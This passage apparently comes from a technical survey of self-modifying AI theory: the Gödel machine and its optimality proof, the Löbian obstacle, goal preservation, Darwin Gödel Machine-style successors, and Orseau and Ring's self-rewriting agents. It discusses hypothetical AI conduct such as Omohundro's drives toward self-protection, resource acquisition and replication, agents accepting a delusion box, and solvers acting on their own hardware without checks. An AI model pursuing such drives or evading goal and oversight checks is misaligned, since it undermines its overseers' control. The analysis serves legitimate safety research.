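Schmidhuber's main theorem addresses the concern that this procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the first improvement it finds and may get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. He proves that, for any utility function the designer can formalise, and assuming the axiom system is consistent, every rewrite that follows the proof of a target theorem is globally optimal in the sense that running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

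The proof follows from the right side of the target theorem, which is the utility of leaving the program alone. In that case the searcher keeps looking, so this utility already accounts for every switchprog that the searcher would later find and run.

For example, suppose the initial program would earn 10 if it never changed, and the searcher has found a switchprog that would earn 12 by installing a faster program without a proof searcher. If the search continued, it would find a better change, and the machine would earn 19, even allowing for the time spent on the extra search. A greedy machine would compare 12 with 10 and rewrite itself. The target theorem is true only if switching now earns more than continuing to search. Since 12 is less than 19, the theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. If the extra search took so much of the machine's life that waiting would earn only 11,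 the theorem would be true and the machine would be right to switch.

The left side looks ahead in the same way. If switchprog leaves a proof searcher in place, its utility includes the effects of all the rewrites that searcher will make. People had asked Schmidhuber what stops a later self-change from being destructive, and whether the machine needs a higher level to supervise its rewriting, then another to supervise that one. He replied that a proof of the target theorem already covers all later self-changes that the present one affects, so no further levels are needed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later used the name "Löbian obstacle" for the problem of whether a machine can find such a proof about a successor that itself relies on proofs.

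"Global" here covers only the alternatives that this searcher would find from this starting point, so the theorem does not compare the present rewrite with better programs that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will perform well before its first rewrite, or that a first rewrite will ever happen.

The axioms must be consistent, because a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove any statement, including a target theorem for whatever switchprog was in memory, which it would then run. Consistent axioms can still lead to a proof that a harmful rewrite is useful, for example if they describe a memory chip as free of errors when it is not. Schmidhuber recognised that physical hardware makes mistakes, and suggested that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. The probabilities then have to be right,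 and the designer has to supply the assumptions behind them.

### Rewrites that the machine never makes

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite useful, so it misses any useful rewrite that it cannot prove useful. Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements cannot be proved. Some of these may be about rewrites, and even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore those rewrites. A real machine also has to ignore rewrites whose proofs are too long for its memory or its lifetime. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable. In those cases, the machine would run its initial solver forever and waste any time it used searching for proofs.

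It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. Rice's theorem establishes that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. Schmidhuber considered the theorem largely irrelevant because it concerns infinite classes of functions, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. The machine also doesn't need to calculate exact utilities, only to prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few moments the change takes, whatever the machine's total reward turns out to be.

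Schmidhuber went further and wrote that the limits of proof "should not worry us", because humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. He repeated the remark in a conference version (Schmidhuber, 2005). The comparison with people is doubtful, because programmers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but not proved correct, and many of those changes turn out well.

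The best answer on Schmidhuber's behalf is that the target theorem concerns expected utility, so the machine could use the probabilities in its axioms to prove that a change is worth trying without proving that it will work. He gives the example of a machine that rewrites its solver to carry out experiments. Such a rewrite can have higher expected utility even if the experiments later show that the old behaviour was best.

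With this answer, what the machine can prove depends heavily on the environment axioms. If they state only that $\mu$ is some computable distribution, a proof of the target theorem has to hold for every computable distribution. For any change in the machine's behaviour, some computable environment rewards the old behaviour more, so hardly any change in behaviour would be provably useful. The designer can avoid this with axioms that weight some environments more heavily than others, as the Speed Prior does. The machine's decisions then depend on that weighting, much as AIXI's depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

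The proof requirement protects the machine's goals against careless change. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not switch to a bogus utility function that would give it huge rewards, because any replacement has to be better according to the present function. He also accepts that in some "uninteresting environments" it is best for the machine to become dumb. If the task is to repeat one pleasurable action as fast as possible for ever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. By the same reasoning, a Gödel machine that maximises reward would have no reason to refuse a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

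### The same test cases as AIXI

A Gödel machine behaves differently from AIXI in the two-step example, where AIXI accepts a reward of 0.2 for installing a program that always outputs 0. To evaluate the left side of the target theorem, the machine derives from its hardware axioms that the installed program will output 0 at step two, so rewriting is worth 0.2. The right side is the utility of keeping the present program, which is 1 if that program will output 1. In that case the target theorem is false, and a machine with correct axioms cannot prove it.

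If the present solver were so poor that it would output 0 anyway, keeping it would be worth nothing, and accepting the 0.2 would be correct. The Gödel machine's calculation reflects this because it uses the program that will run, including its faults. For the same reason, a Gödel machine, unlike AIXI, can assign value to a better decision rule. Schmidhuber did not present this as an advantage of his design, and his comparison with AIXI is mostly about computation.

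The protection covers only changes made through switchprog. The solver's ordinary outputs need no proof, so if the machine controls a robot arm that can pull out the machine's memory chips, the solver might use the arm without any theorem about the consequences. Schmidhuber's basic model doesn't represent this danger, since the environment reaches the machine's state only through its inputs. He suggests that a Gödel machine with a 100-year life might spend 10 of those years building itself faster hardware, but doesn't work out how the hardware axioms would change.

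Having a description of itself does not help a Gödel machine in the game against a copy either. Suppose two identical Gödel machines have solvers that would cooperate, their axioms state the payoffs, and each has one chance to rewrite itself before it moves. The copy is part of $Env(t_1)$, which is the same on both sides of the target theorem. As with AIXItl, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, so each machine can prove that it should become a defector, and both get 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Schmidhuber does not discuss such games, but this result follows from the form of the theorem. It suggests that the problem Yudkowsky found in AIXItl came from how the agent compares its options, since a machine with a full description of its own program has the same problem.

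### Speed, and the parts that stay fixed

| | AIXI | AIXItl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Incomputable | Computable, with about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle after a long setup | Computable, with a share of the time going to proof search |
| Fixed parts | The whole equation | The axioms, the proof search and the rule for choosing a candidate | The hardware and the memory it reserves |
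| Description of its own program | None | Proofs cover the candidate programs but not the loop that selects among them | Axioms cover the whole initial program |
| Constant slowdowns | Not applicable | Permanent | Removable, if the machine can prove that removing them pays |
| Goal | Total reward | Total reward | Any utility function that the designer can formalise |

Schmidhuber objected most to the slowdowns. Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's speed by how its running time grows, ignoring constant factors, so an algorithm can be optimal by that standard and still be too slow to use. He estimated that the constants in Hutter's methods are typically far above $10^{1000}$. He also criticized HSEARCH, Hutter's algorithm for well-defined mathematical problems. HSEARCH is as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, except for a factor slightly above one and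 an additive constant that may be enormous. It also spends time proving that a program works for every possible input, when the user may want the answer for only one.

The proof searchers in both of Hutter's algorithms never get faster. A Gödel machine's searcher also starts with a large constant overhead, but it can prove theorems about itself and install a faster replacement. The slow searcher still has to find the first proof, however. If its overhead is close to the constants that Schmidhuber attributes to Hutter's methods, the first rewrite would come far too late to be useful. Schmidhuber ended by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the searcher would not have to prove them from scratch.

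Schmidhuber suggested using AIXItl or HSEARCH as the Gödel machine's initial solver, which the machine would replace as soon as it found a provably better strategy. It might replace AIXItl quickly. In his example, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but AIXItl earns nothing during its long setup phase. With a simple set of axioms, a short proof could show that interrupting the setup to press the lever is better. The Gödel machine's utility function counts the setup time, which AIXItl's claim to optimality ignores.

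### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

Eight years after the first paper, nobody had built a complete Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, reported on an attempt at IDSIA to build one and revised the parts of the design that had proved awkward to program. The original formula sums rewards over future time steps, which is hard to implement. The target theorem refers to the switchbit but not to switchprog, the program being evaluated. The 2003 paper also did not make clear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the probabilities and the rewards.

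Their solution relies on continuations, a standard idea in programming languages. A continuation is a representation of what a program will do next, just as a call stack records how it reached its present point. Utility becomes a function of a state and a continuation, and the machine calculates it one instruction at a time. Write $\bar{s}$ for the present state, $s$ for an expected future state and $t$ for the time of the switch. The revised target theorem is

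$$u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{scheduler}\}\big)$$

The scheduler divides time between solver and searcher, so the right side again stands for carrying on as before. The subscript means that the machine evaluates the future state with its current utility function, even if that state contains a rewritten one. Otherwise the machine could raise its score just by rewriting the function that calculates it.

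Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to look for a rewrite that satisfies this theorem. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the required form, as in the 2003 design. It can also start from a candidate, such as a standard compiler optimisation, and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it can show whether the inequality holds or time runs out. The two methods can also be mixed, which is why the title refers to a "family".

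They had built only a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, for a new programming language in which running code can inspect and alter itself. They intended to write the solver, searcher and scheduler in this language. They thought a finished Gödel machine should eventually run in assembly language, close to the hardware, so that it could improve any compiled program. That would require axioms for the processor's full instruction set.

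They also argued that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because the searcher takes a fixed share of the processing time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. But they warned that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would converge on a poor program. A false axiom could do similar damage, so adding the searcher is harmless only if the designer has described the machine and its goal correctly.

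The same two researchers followed with a chapter in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). It covers the theory of self-reflective systems and a construction from nested interpreters, each written in the language it interprets. Wang and Goertzel, in their introduction to the volume, say the chapter presents a formal model that makes only changes it can prove beneficial. They call the model theoretically optimal under certain assumptions.

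The fullest account of the project's progress is *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an October 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Programs running on the virtual machine, now named Sleight, could read and change their own source code, variables and call stack. On an average desktop computer, they had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. A program could easily cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

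The Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". Steunebrink was encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs inside a program that Sleight runs, so that the searcher could reason from them. He named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle and cited Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the data they reason about doesn't change, and in a Gödel machine that data includes the theorem prover while it is running.

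Muehlhauser asked Steunebrink to compare this approach with research in which an agent builds a separate successor. Steunebrink thought that an agent that changes its own running program might disable itself irreversibly, and that an agent that builds a successor might be unable to stop it if it were flawed but powerful. He doubted that anyone could program an ultimate algorithm, start it and wait. He expected that developers would have to spend a long time interacting with such systems, testing and correcting them, much as parents raise children.

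### Testing in place of proof

Schmidhuber had worked on self-modifying programs that rely on tests well before 2003. His success-story algorithm of the 1990s lets a learner change itself, including the way it makes changes. At intervals, it undoes every change that was not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. He reported that such learners had solved a complex task, but he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older algorithm evaluates changes by their past results and does not necessarily select provably optimal ones.

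Later researchers returned to testing once language models could write useful code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that modify their own code. The system keeps an archive of the agents it has produced, and in each round it selects some as parents, each of which alters its own design to produce a new agent. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this system relaxes the requirement of proof in Schmidhuber's design to empirical validation.

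The optimality theorem does not carry over, because a test measures how an agent performs on a set of tasks, whereas the target theorem compares utilities over the rest of the machine's life, including all later rewrites. The problem of local maxima therefore returns. The archive is a practical response to it, since an agent that scores poorly now can remain available as a parent in case its descendants do better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents as a successor, comes closer to Schmidhuber's criterion. It guides the search with an estimate of how productive a clade (an agent together with its descendants) is, whereas the target theorem would have settled this by proof.

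These systems also differ in how much of themselves they can change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can rewrite their own code, but the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents is fixed. Its designers left changing this to future work. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles AIXItl in having a fixed procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, with making the modification procedure editable.

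An agent that relies on tests doesn't have to prove that its successor's proofs are sound, but it does have to assume that a successor that did well on the tests will do well elsewhere. That assumption fails for the selfish AI in Yudkowsky's example.

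## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting one's own proofs, 2006 to 2012

A Gödel machine may have to evaluate a rewrite that contains a new proof searcher. To approve the rewrite, the machine needs some reason to believe what the new searcher will prove, and Löb's theorem limits the reasons it can have. Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955, answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question about whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable.

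### The theorem and a short proof

A formal system T consists of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can code it as a number, and claims about proofs then become claims about numbers. In this way PA can express the claim "PA proves P". Write $\Box P$ for "T proves P" and $\vdash$ for "proves". For PA and any extension of it with checkable axioms, Löb's theorem states:

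$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The sentence $\Box P \to P$ means that if T proves P, then P is true. Anyone who relies on T would accept this for every P, but T can prove it only for those P that it proves. For example, PA proves it for "2 + 2 = 4" because PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a less trivial example using the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Suppose the hypothesis is false, though nobody knows this yet. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove even the modest claim that *if* PA proves the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true, without also proving the hypothesis itself, which is false.

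The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Gödel stated at the end of his 1931 paper, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts. Gödel's theorem says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves $\Box P \to P$. Let T′ be T with "not P" as an extra axiom.
2. T′ proves both $\Box P \to P$ and "not P", so it proves "T does not prove P".
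3. If T′ were inconsistent, T could prove P by assuming "not P" and deriving a contradiction. So if T does not prove P, T′ is consistent. This argument is simple enough for T′ to prove.
4. T′ therefore proves that T′ is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent.
5. Since T′ is inconsistent, T proves P, by the argument in step 3.

Löb's theorem restricts only what PA can prove about its own reliability. It gives no reason to doubt PA's theorems, which nearly every mathematician believes are all true.

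### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

Yudkowsky studied Löb's theorem with Marcello Herreshoff, who had trained for mathematics competitions and worked with him in the summers while attending Stanford. Their collaboration seems to have begun in about 2006. They had certainly connected the theorem with self-modifying AI by the summer of 2008, when Yudkowsky published three relevant posts within six weeks.

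The earliest, *My Kind of Reflection*, appeared on 10 July and does not mention Löb. Yudkowsky asks how an AI should evaluate a rewrite of the part of its code that performs induction, the inference from past cases to future ones. Philosophers have long complained that defending induction by its past success is circular. Yudkowsky thought the AI should still use induction to evaluate the rewrite, because it should use all the information and ability it has, even when thinking about induction. He argued that anyone who would not want the AI to delete its inductive reasoning should not call induction unjustifiable.

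He also wanted the AI to treat its own transistors exactly like transistors in its environment. The post does not mention AIXI, but this requirement conflicts with the Cartesian boundary in Hutter's definition.

Yudkowsky thought the AI should try to maximise the expected utility of its source code, as estimated by its present mind, and that self-consistency would follow as a side effect. He did not want consistency to be the goal because an imaginary map of a city agrees with four copies of itself just as five accurate maps agree with each other. He distinguished the AI's examination of its own code from circular logic but admitted he had not yet formalised the difference.

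Löb's theorem shows that the difference matters for proofs. On 17 August Yudkowsky published *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which presents a cartoon proof that he and Herreshoff had drawn. He remarked in parentheses that being unable to trust a proof system with the same structure as one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". This is the third objection, stated for self-modifying AIs in general.

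The post ends with a puzzle. According to the deduction theorem of ordinary logic, if assuming H allows a proof of F, then "if H, then F" is provable without the assumption. Applied to Löb's theorem, this seems to give $(\Box C \to C) \to C$ for every statement C. Since an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, any C without a proof would then be true, including 2 = 1, which nobody can prove.

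The mistake is to treat an assumption as something T has proved. Löb's theorem requires T itself to prove $\Box C \to C$. Someone who only assumes it is working in a larger system, while $\Box$ still refers to proofs in T. Step 4 of the argument above then fails, because the larger system with "not C" added proves the consistency of a weaker system, T plus "not C", which Gödel's theorem allows. One reader, working through the cartoon's ten steps, found the same error where the proof moves from deriving a statement to claiming that PA proves it.

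So a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Yudkowsky discussed this two days later in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (2008). Someone who trusts PA can express that trust by adding the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every statement P. Yudkowsky called the resulting system PA+1. It proves statements that PA cannot, including PA's consistency. But Löb's theorem also applies to PA+1, so PA+1 cannot prove its own reliability. PA+2 could prove the reliability of PA+1 but not its own, and so on.

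One might try to end this regress with a system whose axioms assert its own reliability. Such a system would prove $\Box P \to P$ for every P, where $\Box P$ now means that the system itself proves P. By Löb's theorem it would then prove every P, including 2 = 1. "As soon as you start trusting yourself, you become unworthy of trust," Yudkowsky wrote. He concluded that people, too, should trust a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, not because it is theirs. The analogy is loose, because people trust themselves only partially and do not draw every consequence of their beliefs. Someone who believes "I am usually right" does not end up believing everything.

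### When a machine needs to trust its proofs

A prover that never changes does not need to prove that it is reliable in general. If a machine built on Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that a bridge will hold, it can cross the bridge without first proving that PA's proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem becomes relevant to self-modification when the machine has to decide now whether to rely on proofs that another program will find later. It cannot check those proofs one by one, so it needs a general reason to trust them.

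A conditional guarantee, such as "if my present proofs are reliable, my successor's will be too", is not enough for a machine to approve a successor that reasons as it does. PA can easily prove this guarantee when the successor also uses PA, but to act on it the machine has to accept that its present proofs are reliable. A machine that acts on whatever follows from the reliability of PA is in effect using PA+1, so it can approve a successor that uses PA but not one that also uses PA+1. Each generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

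### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to check a rewrite

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently rational AI systems would tend to pursue certain subgoals whatever their final goals. Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems in AI safety, lists these subgoals as self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement.

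The argument for goal preservation is that a machine evaluates a proposed rewrite by its present goal. Suppose a machine values planting trees and expects to plant 1,000 of them. A rewrite would make it value collecting stamps instead, and it would then plant only 10 trees. The machine compares 10 with 1,000 and rejects the rewrite. How much the later machine would value its stamps makes no difference. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die.

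Gandhi's refusal depends on knowing what the pill does. Suppose instead that the tree-planting machine considers a rewrite that would double its output to 2,000 trees but has a probability $p$ of replacing its goal with stamp collecting. The expected number of trees after the rewrite is

$$2000(1-p) + 10p = 2000 - 1990p$$

This exceeds 1,000 whenever $p$ is below about 0.503. The machine would therefore accept even odds of losing its goal, although it values nothing else. Wanting to preserve a goal does not stop the machine from taking large risks with it, and does not help the machine determine $p$.

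Small risks also accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Proofs are attractive for this reason. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about the 2013 paper, explains that a proof has no significant chance of failing independently at each step, provided that its axioms are true. Yudkowsky therefore thought that something like mathematical reasoning might suit certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of an AI's development.

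The survey quotes a summary by Daniel Dewey, who wrote about agents that learn what to value. Dewey takes Gandhi's pill as a sign that self-improvement can preserve goals, and the reliability of formal proof as a sign that long chains of self-improvement are possible. But in a long chain each machine must approve the next, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult when they all use the same proof system. Gandhi's pill explains why a machine would want its successors to keep its goal, but not how it could prove that the next one will.

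The gap also weakens the prediction that AI systems will try to improve themselves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the incentives are more complicated than classic arguments for AI risk assume. One complication comes from Omohundro's own premise that a machine wants to keep its goal. If a cautious machine cannot tell whether a rewrite would preserve that goal, it has a reason to leave its program alone.

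### The open problems of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 Yudkowsky said that he could not formalize the argument about Gandhi's pill, for two reasons. First, the existing mathematics of expected utility went into infinite loops when an agent considered modifying the part of itself that does the modifying. Second, because of Löb's theorem, he did not know how to design a self-modifying AI that would not inspect itself, conclude that it could not trust anything it proved, and delete its proof system.

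A strictly proof-based design seems unlikely to delete its own reasoning. Löb's theorem leaves such a machine without a proof that its reasoning is reliable, but a Gödel machine would delete that reasoning only if it could prove that it would be better off without it. Otherwise, it would keep its program and might reject good rewrites indefinitely.

Under the heading of "reflective decision theory", Muehlhauser's survey, whose latest references are from 2011, covers the problem of how an agent considering a radical change to how it makes decisions can ensure that its expected utility stays the same or rises. He cites Yudkowsky's view that current decision theories run into trouble with Löb's theorem here. Muehlhauser warned that he had probably stated all of the survey's problems poorly and that they were still far from mathematically precise. Yudkowsky thought this lack of precision was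 the main obstacle, and guessed that 95% of the difficulty would be in working out which theorem was worth proving.

The forum post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* simplifies the question by considering a self-modifying AI in a fixed environment with no uncertainty. The AI has a complete description of this environment, including its own place in it, and a deduction engine that proves mathematical statements. People generally think their beliefs are probably true, so they would not alter themselves to stop acting on them. The problem is how to formalise this kind of trust. Because the AI's description of the world includes its own program, the first two objections to AIXI need not arise in this setting, and only the third remains.

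There was still little to read on the subject in March 2013, when Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cited a quick talk he had given at a Summit as the main online description of what he called the "Löb Problem". According to the LessWrong wiki's *Löb's theorem*, the topic was a major focus of his institute from perhaps 2011 to 2016.

AIXI plays almost no part in these discussions. Muehlhauser's survey does not name AIXI, but it discusses two of AIXI's components under other headings. It criticises reinforcement learning because maximising reward does not match human goals, and it describes Solomonoff induction as a good but improvable account of prediction. Neither passage mentions Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky's complaint about infinite loops could apply to the tradition AIXI belongs to, but AIXI's own equation ends at cycle $m$ instead of looping. The equation also does not represent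 the maximiser as something an action could change.

### Proofs that make themselves true

The survey also mentions the five-and-ten problem, a difficulty for agents that reason about their own choices. Readers complained that the survey described a different problem. In their version, an agent choosing between \$5 and \$10 reasons that it always takes the larger sum, so if it took the \$5, \$5 would have to be more than \$10. It therefore takes the \$5. One reader suspected a connection with Löb's theorem, and a deliberately simple program makes the connection exact.

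Suppose the program searches for a proof of P, the statement "If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing." It takes the \$5 if it finds a proof and the \$10 otherwise. If P is provable, the program finds the proof and takes the \$5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and the program takes the \$5.

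The argument assumes an unlimited search, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length, and it applies here if the limit is high enough. Every step of the proof is valid. The error is in the decision rule, which uses a statement about an action the program never takes as a prediction of what that action would cause.

AIXI does not make this mistake, because its hypotheses take its action as an input and assign percepts to each possible action. It therefore never reasons from a description of what it will do. This lack of self-description is also the basis of the second objection.

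The same mechanism can also produce good results. Critch's FairBot is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet and the limit on proof length is high enough, each finds the proof and both cooperate. One would expect both to defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other, and Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked about this got it wrong at first. The two FairBots don't need identical code, so the approach is less fragile than the programs that compare source code. AIXItl's candidates have no comparable way to link their own move to a copy's.

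### Why AIXI and AIXItl avoid the problem

Löb's theorem does not apply to AIXI, which has no axioms and proves no sentences. AIXI does have a kind of self-trust, however, which comes from the rules of probability. Hold its actions fixed and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be its next two percepts. Then

$$\xi(x_2) = \sum_{x_1} \xi(x_1)\, \xi(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

The term $\xi(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is the probability AIXI will assign to $x_2$ after seeing $x_1$. Its present probability for $x_2$ is therefore the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. AIXI defers to its future beliefs without having to prove them reliable.

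This trust assumes that the same mixture will produce the later beliefs and that the same maximiser will act on them. The assumption fails if an action installs a different program, as in the two-step example. A proof-based machine limited by Löb's theorem may reject a good successor. AIXI does not evaluate the successor at all, so it may accept a bad one.

AIXItl uses proofs, but Löb's theorem does not obstruct it because it never replaces its proof checker. A machine could also replace its checker without meeting this obstacle if it proved that a faster checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, because this is a statement about how two programs behave. It could not prove in general that whatever either checker accepts is true. Amin, in 2026 work on systems that modify themselves, separates a mechanical "gate", such as a proof checker, from the proposer who submits a change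 with evidence for it. Amin's examples of changes include new axiom schemas, and the step from PA to PA+1 adds one. A gate that accepted only proofs in PA could approve the faster checker as equivalent to the old one, but it would have to reject PA+1, even though most mathematicians would consider its new axioms true.

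## Orseau and Ring's universal agents that choose their own next program, 2011

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied machines that act on proofs. In 2011 Laurent Orseau, of AgroParisTech in Paris, and Mark Ring, of IDSIA, instead used AIXI's method of weighing computable universes and changed AIXI's equation so that an action could include rewriting the agent's own program. Their paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, is the first in the proceedings of that year's conference on *Artificial General Intelligence*, which also contain Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's report on the Gödel machine. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that Orseau and Ring won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize at the conference.

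Orseau and Ring complained that the usual theory unrealistically assumes that agents exist outside their environment. They removed this assumption in two steps, first letting the agent rewrite its own program and then letting the environment read that program too. They cited the Gödel machine as a different treatment of a related problem. Their agents have no axioms and do not search for proofs, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them.

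### Five agents with different aims

AIXI maximises reward. Orseau and Ring wanted to know whether agents with other aims would rewrite themselves in the same circumstances, so they described a general agent with three replaceable parts. The prior $\rho$ gives a positive weight to every program that might be the universe. The utility function $u$ gives every history a score, nominally between 0 and 1. The horizon function $w(t, k)$ sets the weight that an agent deciding at step $t$ gives to the utility at a later step $k$.

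Write $|h|$ for the length of a history $h$, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ for the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$. The value of a history, and of an action that follows it, are then

$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value. It becomes a version of AIXI if the reward is part of the observation, $u$ is the latest reward and each program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Orseau and Ring discuss four learning agents of this kind and add a survival agent, whose only task is to keep its program from changing.

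| Agent | Utility at a step | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | All steps up to $m$ ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if it achieves its goal at that step, otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving at each one |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the prediction of the observation is correct, otherwise 0 | All steps up to $m$ ahead, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total weight of the universes that still fit the history | Only the step exactly $m$ ahead |
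| Survival | 1 if its program is still the original one, otherwise 0 | All steps up to $m$ ahead, equally |

The goal-seeking agent can achieve its goal only once, and halving the weight at each step makes it prefer the shortest route. It needs no reward signal, because its utility is computed directly from its observations.

The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents are easy to confuse. Suppose two hypotheses about a sealed box each have half the total weight and disagree about what is inside. Opening the box eliminates one of them, so the remaining weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and the knowledge-seeking agent gains. The prediction-seeking agent would rather leave the box shut, because opening it would carry an even chance of a wrong guess.

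For each learning agent, Orseau and Ring also define an informed version that knows the true universe from the start. They use this version to measure how well the learner does.

### The code and the machine that runs it

Since AIXI is incomputable, it is unclear what rewriting its program would mean. To solve this, Orseau and Ring divide the agent into two parts. The code $c$ is a text of perhaps tens of kilobytes that exists in the real world and can change. The executor $E$ is an oracle, an imaginary machine that finishes any computation instantly, even an infinite one.

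At each step, the executor runs the current code on the history. The code outputs a pair $\langle a, c \rangle$, where $a$ is an action and $c$ is the text of the program that will run at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself outputs its current text again. If the code gives no valid output or never halts, the executor takes a default action and keeps the current program.

Because the next program is half of every output, the agent has to compare programs in the same way as it compares actions.

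### From AIXI's equation to equation (4)

Putting the two value formulas together gives the value of an action in one line. With $h' = hao$ for the history one step later,

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\Big[\, w(t, |h'|)\, u(h') + \max_{a'} v_t(h'a') \,\Big]$$

The maximum inside the bracket contains AIXI's assumption that the same maximiser will choose the next action. Orseau and Ring replace it with whatever the chosen program would in fact output. Given the history $h'$, program $c$ outputs $c(h')$, which is again an action together with a next program. Their equation (4) therefore values a pair as

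$$v_t(h, \langle a, c \rangle) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\Big[\, w(t, |h'|)\, u(h') + v_t\big(h', c(h')\big) \,\Big]$$

The agent's initial program, $c_0$, outputs the pair of an action and a next program, $c$, that has the highest value. $c$ then makes the next choice, and it picks the highest-valued pair only if it is also a program that maximises.

The utility function, prior and horizon in this formula belong to the agent that is deciding now. Even if a successor's utility function gives every history the top score, the present agent uses that function only to predict how the successor will act. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber made the same choice for the Gödel machine. Everitt and colleagues later treated equation (4) as equivalent to their own "realistic" value.

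In the two-step example, a rewrite gives a reward of 0.2 and installs a program that always outputs 0. If the agent rewrites itself, $c(h')$ is output 0, which gives no reward, so the pair is worth $0.2 + 0 = 0.2$. If it keeps its program, $c_0(h')$ is output 1, so the pair is worth $0 + 1 = 1$. The agent therefore declines the rewrite that AIXI accepts.

In equation (4), the environment receives the action $a$ but not the program $c$, so it cannot reward an agent for a rewrite, as the example requires. Orseau and Ring's next equation, in the second half of the paper, includes the program in the action that the environment receives and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

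AIXI declines only if universes that stop responding after a rewrite have enough weight in its mixture. An agent that uses equation (4) does not depend on these weights, because it gets the value of 0 at step two from the text of the installed program. It doesn't need to have seen other machines break.

### An optimal agent that may never rewrite itself

Orseau and Ring claim in Statement 1 that an agent using equation (4) is optimal with respect to its own prior, utility function and horizon. If a better program $c^*$ exists and the agent's set of candidate programs is large enough to include it, the agent will calculate what $c^*$ would do, find that it has a higher expected value, and install it. A program that makes poor choices gets a low value, so the agent rejects it.

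They go further and argue that the agent may never need to install a new program, because it can work out what the best program would do next and take that action itself. If a very simple program is best, the agent can copy its behaviour and still change course if the universe turns out differently.

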